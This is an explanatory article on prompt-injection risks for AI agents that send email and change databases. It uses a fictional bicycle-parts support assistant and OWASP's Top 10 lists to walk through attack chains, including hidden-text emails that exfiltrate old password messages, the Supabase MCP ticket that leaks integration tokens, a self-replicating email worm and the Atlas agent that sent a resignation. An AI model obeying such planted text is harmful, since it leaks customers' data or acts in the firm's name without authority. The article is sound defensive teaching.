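# Security risks of AI agents that can send email or change databases, and the OWASP guidance

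## How a language-model agent reads, decides and acts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a larger program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and continues until a task is done. It acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request, such as sending an email or updating a database record. An agent that handles mail or customer records reads a lot of text from strangers, and it acts with the access rights of the firm that runs it. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger's text steers the model, which gives the stranger some use of those rights.

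A model without tools can do harm only through a person. In the office workflow described in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the model suggests a list of steps and a person carries them out, sending the email and then updating the customer record. Granados objects to the wasted time, but this workflow also gives the person a chance to notice that an email is about to go to the wrong address. An agent carries out the steps itself, so nobody has that chance unless its developer deliberately adds human review.

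OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes two lists of the risks that follow. Both are written for readers who know how an agent works and whose permissions it uses. A small invented example makes these two points easier to understand.

### An assistant for a support mailbox

A hypothetical twelve-person firm sells bicycle parts by post, and its customers email one support address. The firm's developer has set up an assistant whose only tasks are to answer customers' questions about their orders and to correct a customer's contact details when that customer asks. Each morning a support clerk asks it to work through the new messages, then reads a short summary when it finishes. Nobody checks individual emails before they go out, or individual database changes.

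The assistant has five tools. Two use the mailbox's own account. The other three connect to the customer database through a role, a named identity to which the database's administrator grants rights. The database commands SELECT, UPDATE and DELETE read, change and remove records.

| Tool | What it does | Account or role | Right it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mailbox` | Returns messages, old and new | Support mailbox account | Read all mail in the mailbox |
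| `send_email` | Sends a message to any address | Support mailbox account | Send mail as the firm |
| `find_customer` | Returns a customer's record and orders | Database role `support_agent` | SELECT on all customers and orders |
| `update_customer` | Changes fields in a customer's record | Database role `support_agent` | UPDATE on all customers and orders |
| `delete_customer` | Removes a customer's record and orders | Database role `support_agent` | DELETE on all customers and orders |

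The agent has no web browser, no access to payments and no way to run other programs. It does have a delete tool, which its task doesn't require. The tool came with a ready-made database connector, and the developer left it switched on.

The firm is fictional, but its set-up resembles the examples OWASP warns about in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. One is a personal assistant that should only summarise a mailbox but has a mail plugin that can also send messages. Another is a tool meant for reading data that logs in to its database with an account that can also change and delete records.

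### One morning's run, step by step

Before the model does anything, the agent's software assembles the context window, which is all the text the model sees at one step. At the start of the morning, the window holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each of the five tools and its arguments, and the clerk's request, but no text written by customers yet.

The model uses this to produce its first output, which here is a tool call, though it could also be ordinary prose. A tool call is a structured request to run one tool with stated arguments, and this one is to run `read_mailbox` for unread messages. The model's output ends with the request. The software then extracts the tool's name and arguments, logs in to the mail server with the support account's password, and fetches the messages.

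*How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the model only outputs requests and other code carries them out. The model receives the developer's description of a tool and, after the tool runs, the result, but it never receives the tool's code.

The software then sends the model a new request containing everything in the previous one, the model's tool call and the result, which is the text of the messages from the mailbox. In Anthropic's format, the result goes in a labelled block inside a user message, the same kind of message that carries the clerk's request. The context window now holds the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and text from whoever wrote to the support address that night, and the model works from all of it together, even though the parts are labelled differently.

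Suppose one of the new messages is from a customer, Ines Duarte, who has moved house and wants to know when order 4471 will arrive. The model calls `find_customer` with her email address, and the software returns her record and orders. On its next step the model makes two calls at once, which Anthropic's format allows. Schematically, the call that sends the mail looks like this:

```
{
  "tool": "send_email",
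  "arguments": {
    "to": "ines.duarte@example.com",
    "subject": "Your order 4471",
    "body": "Your parcel leaves our warehouse on Thursday ..."
  }
}
```

And the call that changes her address:

```
{
  "tool": "update_customer",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_id": 2093,
    "set": { "address": "14 Mill Lane, Leeds" }
  }
}
```

For the second call the software builds an ordinary database command and runs it under the role `support_agent`:

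```
UPDATE customers
SET address = '14 Mill Lane, Leeds'
WHERE customer_id = 2093;
```

The software returns both results to the model, which writes its summary for the clerk. The loop ends because this output contains no tool call. The exchange took four requests to the model and four tool calls. A morning with thirty messages would take many more, and each round would add text to the context window.

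The model filled in the recipient, the customer number and the new address in the two calls. The tool's description sets the format of a call, so `to` must hold an email address and `customer_id` a number. A call with a stranger's address in `to`, or another customer's number in `customer_id`, has the same format, and software that checks only the format will run it.

The developer can check more than that, because the developer's own code runs between the call and the action. Mail and database tools normally work this way. According to Anthropic, most tool traffic goes to functions that developers define and run themselves. Anthropic runs a few other tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the operation has usually already happened by the time the developer's software sees the call. When developers run the mail tool themselves, their code can block an email to an unknown address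 before sending it. The loop doesn't require this check, and the bicycle firm doesn't make it.

Few firms write all of this connecting code themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a supplier wrap a mailbox or a database in a small program called a server, whose tools any compatible agent can call. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents MCP as an open standard for connecting AI applications to data sources and tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*), and by July 2026 the project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

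### Whose authority an action uses

When the address in record 2093 changes, several parties with very different powers have contributed. Saying that the assistant changed it is therefore too imprecise for security purposes.

Weeks earlier, the developer had chosen the agent's five tools, written its standing instructions, stored the mailbox password and picked the database role. Those choices limited what any later text could make the agent do. OWASP's entry on excessive agency starts from the point that developers grant agents their ability to act.

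The clerk gives the assistant a task, but the assistant carries it out with its own permissions. Suppose the firm lets clerks view and correct customer records but lets only the manager delete them. The assistant's role can delete records, so an assistant working for a clerk can do something the clerk may not. OWASP describes a similar case, in which a tool meant to read one user's documents logs in with a privileged account and can therefore open everyone's. It recommends carrying out each action in the context of the particular user. In practice that often means using OAuth, a protocol that lets a person grant an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The grant has a scope, such as "read mail" without "send mail", which the mail service enforces.

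The model chooses which call to make and with which arguments. In the bicycle firm's design, the software carries out any well-formed call, so that choice is enough to trigger an action even though the model has no account or access rights of its own.

The mail server then checks that the login for the support mailbox is valid and sends the message, which reaches its recipient as genuine mail from the firm. The database checks that `support_agent` holds the UPDATE right on the table. Neither system has the information to check why the request was made or whose words prompted it. This separation is part of the design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its specification keeps the full conversation with the host, the application that contains the agent, and gives each server only the context it needs. The host also handles the user's authorisation and consent. This keeps the conversation private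 from the servers, but it also means that a database server that receives a delete request has no access to the email that led to it.

Ines Duarte has no login, role or authority in this system. But her message was in the context window when the model chose its calls, and it rightly influenced them, because a support assistant that ignored what customers wrote would be useless. Anyone else who knows the support address can influence the model's calls in the same way.

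In the design above, the mailbox password stays inside the software and the model never sees it. But in the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the leaders of OWASP's work on agents, warns that agents often reuse user or service credentials that sit in their context, their memory or a tool's response, even where nobody meant to pass those credentials on. The model can copy a credential in its context window, like any other text there, into the arguments of its next call. An account's rights can then be used more widely than the developer who set them up intended.

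### OWASP and its two lists

OWASP is an open community that works on software security. A non-profit foundation supports it, nearly everyone involved is a volunteer, and its publications are free. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine or inspect firms or order anyone to follow its advice.

OWASP's GenAI Security Project handles its work on language models and produces the two lists relevant here. The older list, the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, covers all applications that use a language model, including simple chatbots. It has had three editions, in 2023, 2025 and August 2026. OWASP (2026) credits the latest to hundreds of contributors who, for the first time, weighed their own ranking against thousands of real incidents. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a reference page for programmers, the new edition kept all ten categories from 2025 but moved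 eight of them to new positions. The number in a label gives the category's position in one edition only, so Excessive Agency is LLM06 in the 2025 list but third in the 2026 list.

The other list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers only agents. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative, which wrote the list. OWASP released it in December 2025, although the full title ends in "for 2026". OWASP (2025) reports more than a year of work, input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, and a review board with members from NIST (the American standards agency), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Their involvement gives the list some weight as expert opinion, but it has no legal force.

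Both lists apply to the bicycle firm, since its assistant is both an application with a language model and an agent. OWASP's *Resources Library* also includes a cross-reference that covers 51 vulnerabilities from four separate lists. In September 2026, the project announced that it had taken over the Agent Control Standard, a standard for enforcing rules while an agent is running.

OWASP describes itself as free from commercial pressure and unaffiliated with any technology company, but its GenAI project has corporate sponsors, and many of the project's volunteers work for companies that sell security products. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, is an executive at Exabeam, and Keren Katz, who co-leads the agentic list, works at Tenable. I see no sign that this has led to bad advice. Some of the most useful items cost next to nothing, and a read-only database role is free. But readers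 can expect these volunteers to take the threat seriously, since their employers sell to customers who do.

Neither list is a certification standard. OWASP's general position, given in *Assessment and Certification*, a page from a different OWASP standard, is that it certifies no vendors, verifiers or software. The best guide to treating a Top 10 is what OWASP writes about its oldest one, for web applications, which companies have used as an unofficial standard since 2003. OWASP calls that list primarily an awareness document, and a bare minimum for anyone who insists on coding or testing against it. Part of the difficulty is that the entries describe risks, and a tester can't simply run a check for a risk such as "insecure design". Entries like Excessive Agency present the same difficulty, because a tester can list an agent's tools and rights but must also know what the agent is for.

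## Prompt injection: text that an agent reads and obeys

Ines Duarte's email changed what the support assistant did, as it should have. Suppose that the next morning a stranger emails an ordinary question about delivery times. Below the question, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added instructions for the assistant to look up a particular customer and send her home address to an outside account. A clerk who opened the email would see only the question, but the software passes all the text to the model, without the colours. If the model follows these instructions, the software receives one call to `find_customer` and one to `send_email`, both in the right format, and runs them.

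The programmer Simon Willison named this kind of attack prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, the attacker plants text where the application is likely to fetch it, instead of entering it directly.

### OWASP's definition

Prompt injection has been LLM01, the first entry, in all three editions of OWASP's list for language-model applications. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines it as occurring when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways", without specifying whose intentions count. The 2026 entry refers to the application developer's intentions, according to summaries in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) and by Respan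 (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents.

In a direct injection, the user's own input alters the model's behaviour. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its standing instructions by asking it to disregard them and repeat the start of its document. In an indirect injection, the text comes from an external source that the model processes, such as a website or a file. In OWASP's example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page makes the model put an image link in its answer that sends the private conversation to an outside address.

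The clerk is the user of the bicycle firm's assistant, so an injection in a customer's email is indirect. If the firm put a chatbot on its website, the customer would be the user, and the same request typed into the chat would be direct. The two terms describe the route the text takes, not how hostile its author is. Pasted text is harder to classify. If the clerk copies a customer's message into the morning's request, it counts as direct under the 2025 wording because it arrives as the user's input, even though the clerk wrote none of it. In Respan's paraphrase of the 2026 entry, indirect injection involves content that the user neither wrote nor saw, but the clerk has seen at least the visible part of the message.

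Neither form requires an attacker. OWASP describes a company that puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction uses a model to improve a résumé and accidentally triggers the detection. The injected text also doesn't have to be visible to people, as long as the model processes it.

The 2026 edition widens the entry. Respan lists retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, the model's intermediate reasoning and persistent memory as possible carriers. The 2025 entry already included a prompt hidden in an image, so only sound and video seem to be new, although Respan presents instructions hidden in images as an addition too. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another security vendor's summary, also mentions injections that persist in memory and the wider damage when the model's output drives an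 agent.

### Why the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent

A language model processes its whole context window as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. The labels that mark a user's message or a tool result are also tokens in that sequence, and the model learned in training how much weight to give them.

Developers train models to prioritize a user's request over instructions in a tool result. This makes prompt injection less likely to succeed but doesn't prevent it entirely, and an attacker whose first email fails can reword it and send another.

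*Prompt Injection*, a page by Sarsekar and Mirzan on OWASP's community site, describes prompt injection as comparable to command injection, in which a program runs someone's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. David C has noticed that many people with web security experience assume the two problems are alike, which can undermine their defences.

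His objection is easier to follow with a query in view. Suppose that `find_customer` can also search by surname, and that the developer's code builds the database command by pasting the surname into a template. For Ines Duarte this works:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Duarte'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the value begins and ends. Now a Mr O'Brien writes in:

```
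SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe in Mr O'Brien's name as the closing quotation mark. It takes the value to be the letter O, tries to interpret the rest of the name as SQL, and returns an error. An attacker can deliberately put working SQL after the apostrophe, and the database may then run it with the rights of `support_agent`, which in this firm include changing and deleting every customer's record.

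The standard remedy is a parameterized query, in which the command has a placeholder where the value will go:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
```

The software sends this command to the database, which parses it as an instruction to compare one column with one value. The database then takes in the value, `O'Brien`, and compares it with the stored surnames as a string of characters. It never parses the value as SQL, so no choice of characters can turn the value into a command, and the developer doesn't have to know what an attack looks like.

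A prompt can look much the same. The developer writes "Answer the customer's question in the message below" and leaves a gap for the message. But the software fills the gap and sends the model everything together, so the model's actions aren't fixed before the message can affect them. The assistant also has to interpret the message to decide what to do next, whereas the database treats `O'Brien` only as data. For example, a message with Ines Duarte's new address is supposed to lead to a call to `update_customer`.

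David C writes that inside a model there is no distinction between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'". He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. According to Respan, OWASP's 2026 entry also notes that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterized query. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, whom ReversingLabs quotes in its article on the new list, calls the flaw architectural.

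Predicting the next token doesn't stop a model from learning to tell a quoted order from a real one, and models do learn this to some extent. David C himself reports that marking external content as data can make injection harder. His point about tokens is therefore weaker than his point that current models don't enforce the boundary between instructions and data. A developer can show that a parameterized query will treat any surname as a value, but nobody can show that a model will treat any email as data. Because an attacker chooses what the email says, good behaviour on typical emails is weak reassurance.

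Parameterized queries are still worth using in the assistant's tools, but they only prevent input from altering the database command. If the stranger's email leads the model to put a false address in record 2093, a parameterized UPDATE will store that address.

David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will always be open to confusion, so they have to limit the harm this can cause. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

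He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection as companies build language models into most of their applications. SQL injection was known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. Those websites at least had a remedy to adopt. OWASP gives similar practical advice in its 2026 edition. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it tells developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and what its output can reach.

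### Jailbreaks, phishing and plain mistakes

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules, for instance to explain how to make a weapon. OWASP has changed how it classifies jailbreaking in its prompt injection entry, *LLM01*. An earlier version used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. The 2025 version treats it as one form of prompt injection, in which the input causes the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. Respan reports that the 2026 version places it within direct injection.

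The narrower meaning is more useful for agents. The stranger's email asks the assistant to look up a customer and send a message, which are both routine tasks for it. A model that reliably refuses to explain weapons may still comply, because neither task is dangerous in general. The remedies also differ. OWASP considers updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms necessary against jailbreaking. A bicycle shop can't retrain a model, but it can change which tools its assistant has.

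Unlike a phishing email, a prompt injection doesn't need to convince a person, and it can be placed where no person will look. A clerk who receives a fake email from the manager asking for a customer's address might believe it, but might also notice the odd tone or ask the manager in person. OWASP's examples of prompt injection include instructions in several languages, instructions encoded as strings of characters, and a résumé with an instruction split into pieces that take effect when the model reads them together.

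Some frauds would work on both the clerk and the assistant. Suppose an impostor emails in Ines Duarte's name and gives a new address, hoping to collect her parcel. If the assistant updates the record, it is following the developer's instructions but has misidentified the sender. A model immune to prompt injection would make the same error. The firm needs a way to check who is asking, such as a confirmation sent to the contact details already on file.

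The assistant can also make mistakes that no text told it to make. If the database holds two customers named Duarte, the model may put the wrong number in `customer_id`. OWASP's definition doesn't cleanly separate such mistakes from prompt injection, because it includes accidental injection, which might cover a confusingly worded email. A workable test is whether some text in the context window acted as an instruction that neither the developer nor the user had authorised.

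A mistaken database update and one caused by prompt injection can look identical in the tool call, so an investigator also needs to see the model's input. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He adds that failed calls deserve attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts.

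### Where planted text can enter

Text from strangers can reach the model by several routes, the most obvious being the support mailbox. The bicycle firm's assistant already has some of these routes. It would gain others with small additions, such as reading attachments, keeping notes between sessions or checking parcels with a courier.

| Entry point | Who could write there | What planted text might ask for |
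|---|---|---|
| Mail body | Anyone who knows the support address | Send a customer's address to an outside account |
| Attachment | Anyone who can send a file, or alter one before a customer forwards it | Change the contact details in another customer's record |
| Database field | Customers whose words the firm stores, and any program or person with write access | Copy outside recipients into replies about an order |
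| Tool result | The courier, or anyone whose text the courier's system returns | Delete an order because it has supposedly been cancelled |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text influenced an earlier session | Treat a particular sender as a manager from now on |

The mail body is also a tool result, since it reaches the model through `read_mailbox`. The courier's tracking data has a separate row because developers tend to think of it as information from a business partner, but a tracking page can contain a delivery note that a stranger typed.

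Text stored in a database can similarly lose any sign of who wrote it. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to add a delivery instruction to her record, and the assistant copies her words into a notes field. When `find_customer` later returns that field with her name and orders, the note looks like the firm's own data because nothing shows that an outsider wrote it. If the developer has decided to distrust emails but trust the database, her words are now treated as trusted even though no one has checked them.

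An agent's memory can let an injection take effect long after it was planted. Some agents save notes at the end of a session and load them into the context window at the start of the next. Invicti points out that an injection in such a store affects every later interaction that reads from it. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) describes attacks that use this, in which the planted text may take effect only after some time or when a condition is met. One weakness it identifies is software that replays stored messages across sessions without proper validation. A simple version of the problem can occur even without a special memory feature. The bicycle firm's `read_mailbox` returns old messages as well as new ones, so a planted email that did nothing in March is still there when the assistant searches the mailbox in June.

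### Whose instruction counts

In ordinary office work, the assistant will soon need to follow instructions that come from neither the developer nor the clerk, so it can't treat everything else it reads as only information.

Ines Duarte is neither the developer nor the clerk, but the assistant's job includes correcting a customer's details when that customer asks. She therefore has the authority to request changes, but only to her own record. Suppose she emails, "Please change the address for customer 2093 to 14 Mill Lane". That request is legitimate from her, but the same sentence from another customer would be an attempt to divert her parcels.

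A filter that works from the text alone gives the same result whenever it receives the same words, so it must either let the other customer's email through or block Ines Duarte. Better training doesn't help, because the sentence itself doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

David C warns against blocking known phrases, since an attack can be reworded in endless ways. OWASP still includes input filtering among its measures, and a filter may catch crude or repeated attacks, but it can't show whether a request comes from someone entitled to make it.

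Delegation is harder to handle. Suppose the clerk tells the assistant, "Do what Bob's email asks." Bob runs the warehouse, and his email asks the assistant to tell four customers that their parcels will be a day late. The clerk has turned Bob's text into an instruction and wants the four emails sent. But suppose Bob's email also asks the assistant to delete last year's orders. The clerk may not have read that far, and couldn't authorise the deletion anyway, since only the manager may delete records in this firm. And if Bob has forwarded a customer's complaint below his own message, "what Bob's email asks" may not include the customer's demands. A person would probably ask the clerk. The model has to work out from a short sentence how much authority the clerk meant to pass on, and if it assumes too much or too little, it departs from what the user intended.

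Policy documents contain many instructions, and many of them are meant for the assistant. For example, the firm might keep a page in a shared folder that says address changes after dispatch must go to the manager. If the developer set up the assistant to consult that page, the assistant should follow it. But if a supplier emails its own returns policy, with equally firm instructions to "all staff", the assistant should be able to report what the policy requires without carrying it out.

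Even the firm's own page can be trusted only while the right people control it. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker modifies a document in a repository that an application retrieves text from, and the altered text misleads the model when a user's question brings it up. The developer who approved the page as a source of instructions has in practice also approved everyone who can edit its folder.

The software around the model can compare the sender's address with the one in record 2093 and refuse an update when they differ, although a sender's address can be faked. It can also keep a list of who may edit the policy folder. Neither check shows how much of Bob's email the clerk meant to approve.

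## Why tools make manipulation more dangerous

If a stranger's text misleads a chatbot that can only write answers, the immediate result is a bad answer. *LLM Risks* (2024), an article by the security consultancy Kroll, notes that people often rate prompt injection as low-impact for this reason. The bicycle firm's assistant can also send email and change records, so the same text could lead it to send a customer's address to a stranger or delete her order.

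Four premises support the claim that this is a serious risk:

1. Outsiders can write text that the agent reads.
2. The model cannot reliably tell that text from instructions it should follow.
3. The agent's tools run with the authority of its user or of the firm that operates it.
4. A tool call takes effect before anyone checks it.

If all four are true, whoever can write to the agent may be able to act with that authority. They won't always succeed, because an unreliable model will follow some planted instructions and ignore others. They can do only what the tools allow. For example, the bicycle firm's assistant has no access to payments, so no email can make it issue a refund.

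### How far each premise holds

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping outsiders' text away from the model. For example, an agent that reads only stock counts from a warehouse scanner receives no text that a stranger could have written. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, recommends never using email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. This works for internal projects, but an agent that handles a support mailbox has to read mail from strangers. Even an agent that accepts mail only from known senders may read a stranger's message if a colleague forwards it.

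Models have become better at resisting planted instructions, which weakens the second premise. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discusses a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent ran in auto mode, where software decides whether to block an action.

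Willison would like to see independent confirmation. The 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they weren't fully independent. Even if they had been, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. A good result for one well-defended programming agent is also weak evidence about a mail assistant that runs on an older or cheaper model. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reported.

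The third premise depends on which permissions the developer chooses. A database role without the DELETE right can't delete records, whatever command the model generates. Tighter permissions reduce what an attacker can gain, but the agent needs some permissions to do its work. Restricting the agent to its user's own rights doesn't protect that user from attack, because a personal mail assistant with those rights can still search and forward all of its owner's mail.

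Many agent programs ask a person to approve each tool call. The fourth premise is false when that person understands the call and can refuse it. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), a post by the database company Supabase, recommends keeping approval switched on but warns that users will tire of it. The bicycle firm uses an assistant so that a clerk doesn't have to deal with thirty emails one by one, and approving every call would bring back much of that work. The premise is true of any agent that runs unattended, and many firms would like to run their agents that way.

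The developer of a mail assistant can change what it reads, what its accounts are allowed to do and who checks its tool calls, but has little control over how reliable the model itself is.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered a simpler version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

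The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. One customer learned the file's name and told the compiler to write debugging output to it. Because the compiler was allowed to write to SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the loss to the compiler serving "two masters". It had some authority from the customer who ran it and some from its licence, but it could not specify to the operating system which to use for a particular file. More exactly, then, a confused deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source and uses authority from one source to carry out a request from another.

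Norm Hardy's "The Confused Deputy" considers having the compiler check file names, but rejects the idea because the billing file, BILL, wasn't the only sensitive file and some people might have a legitimate reason to write to its directory, SYSX. Tymshare instead added a command that let a program switch between its own authority and its user's, but some applications turned out to need more than two authorities. Hardy favours capabilities, which are references that both identify something and carry permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer with no right to the billing file couldn't direct output there.

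The support assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the firm's authority while handling customers' requests, and the database checks only the assistant's role, just as Tymshare's operating system checked only the compiler's licence.

An agent is harder to protect than the compiler. The compiler's code fixed what it would do, and the customer controlled only a file name, whereas a stranger's email can influence which tools the model calls, in what order and with what arguments. Capabilities would still help. If the software gave the model access only to record 2093 while it handled Ines Duarte's message, nothing in that message could make the model change another customer's record. But a planted instruction could still lead the model to misuse its access to record 2093.

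### An attack by email

OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency describes a malicious email that leads a personal assistant to search its owner's inbox and forward sensitive information to the attacker. At the bicycle firm, such an attack could go like this:

1. The attacker emails the support address with a question about brake cables. Below it are instructions to find old messages containing the word "password" and send them to an outside address.
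2. The clerk starts the morning's run. `read_mailbox` returns the new messages, and the attacker's text enters the context window.
3. The model calls `read_mailbox` again, this time for old messages containing "password". The mail server accepts the support account's login and returns them.
4. The model calls `send_email` with the attacker's address in `to` and the old messages in `body`.
5. The mail server sends the email from the firm's real address.
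6. The model writes its summary for the clerk, which may leave out the extra email.

Both tools are working as the developer intended. The attacker exploits the firm's permission to read old mail in step 3 and its permission to send mail in step 4. The old messages would stay inside the firm if the model couldn't send mail. Removing only its access to old mail would still let it send out whatever was already in its context window, including other customers' messages from that morning.

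The damage can spread beyond the mailbox. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines an email that tells his assistant to forward his password reset emails and then delete them from the inbox. Many online services let people reset a password through an emailed link, so an attacker who obtains those links may be able to take over accounts that the agent itself cannot access. Deleting the emails makes the theft harder to notice.

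An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything. In an internal demonstration, OpenAI used an automated attacker to plant a malicious email in the inbox of someone using the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. The user then asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. According to eWeek, the agent found the planted email while scanning the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's updated defences flagged the attempt.

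Because agents receive and send mail, an attack can also spread from one agent to another. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described a self-replicating prompt aimed at AI email assistants. An assistant that processes the message copies the malicious text into mail it sends, and the recipient's assistant may then do the same. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Matsuoka classes this worm as a controlled test on a public collection of Enron emails and reports no spread in the wild.

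*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how text in an email's subject line led Google's Gemini assistant to leak information about other mail through a web browser, but it mentions a worm based on this attack only as a possibility. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a proof of concept, run inside a contained network, in which a language model works out how to break into each new machine. The 2024 worm is still a useful warning because, once it has spread to one colleague's assistant, the next malicious email comes from that colleague's real account, so a list of trusted senders would let it through.

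### An attack through a support ticket

In July 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how to attack a database through an agent without needing an email tool. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the scenario. A firm stores its customers' support tickets in a Supabase database. One of its developers uses Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and has connected the agent to the database through Supabase's MCP server.

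The database has row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each login may read or change. For example, the rules can let customers see only their own tickets. The agent connects through the `service_role` role, which is exempt from these rules.

The attacker needs only the ability to open a support ticket. The ticket contains instructions for the agent to read a table called `integration_tokens` and add everything in it to the ticket as a new message. Tokens of this kind work like passwords that one program uses to log in to another. Nothing happens until the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent fetches them, which puts the attacker's text in the context window. If the model follows the instructions, the agent runs two more commands. Schematically, with made-up column names:

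```
SELECT * FROM integration_tokens;

INSERT INTO support_messages (ticket_id, message)
VALUES (318, '... the tokens ...');
```

The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the tokens. The developer had asked only for a list of tickets.

This was a demonstration, not a theft from a real firm. Supabase replied in September 2025 that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. It also disputed that MCP bypasses row-level security, saying that this security remains fully enforced, but acknowledged that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the database applied its rules correctly, and those rules exempted the role the agent was using. The agent used its own authority to carry out a customer's request, as Hardy's compiler did.

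Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode. Willison points out that this mode would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker could read them. Supabase agrees that the mode blocks writing, but it still considers prompt injection the main concern because a read-only agent can reveal private data in its output. This does little harm if only the developer can see the output and is already allowed to see the tokens, but the attack may work again if the agent has another way to send data to an outsider.

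Supabase had also tried to make the model more resistant to manipulation. It wrapped database query results in warnings not to follow any commands they contained, and it experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Supabase said these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Its documentation tells users never to connect the MCP server to production data, the data that a live service depends on.

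### What can be undone

The same planted text can do very different amounts of harm, depending on the system that processes it.

| System | Loss of secrecy | Wrong data | Lost data | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only chatbot | The conversation, if the answer can carry it to an outsider | A false answer, which a person may act on | None | A reader can discard a false answer, but a leak is permanent |
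| Read-only assistant | Anything it may read, if it has some way to reach an outsider | A false answer or summary; stored records stay as they were | None | Same as for the chatbot |
| Agent with mail and database tools | Anything it may read, sent to any address | False records, and false messages in the firm's name | Any record that its role can delete | Sent mail cannot be recalled; records can be restored only from backups outside the agent's reach |

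Once another company's mail server has accepted an email, the sender can't reliably get it back. The sender can still fix the consequences of some leaks. For example, a firm that discovers a leaked token can cancel it and issue a new one, which makes the stolen copy useless. A leaked home address is harder to fix because the person who lives there can't easily change it.

Deleted records are easier to recover if the firm has a recent backup, although it will lose any changes made since then. False records can be worse, because a missing order will probably lead to a complaint, while a record with the wrong address looks like any other. The firm may post several parcels to that address before anyone notices, and restoring the database won't recover the parcels.

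Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't change them. Matsuoka warns that if an agent's accounts can alter backups or recovery settings, restoring the system may fail. Restoring it may also bring the attack back, because the restored copy can contain the text that caused the damage. In the Supabase scenario, a backup from the night before might restore the malicious ticket along with every lost row. The firm would have to find and remove the ticket before letting the agent read the database again.

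### EchoLeak: a leak without a mail tool

An assistant that can't send email can still leak data, as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows. Copilot searches a user's mail and files to answer questions. Security researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw, which is called EchoLeak and listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral explain that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, but one email from an outsider was enough to get data out.

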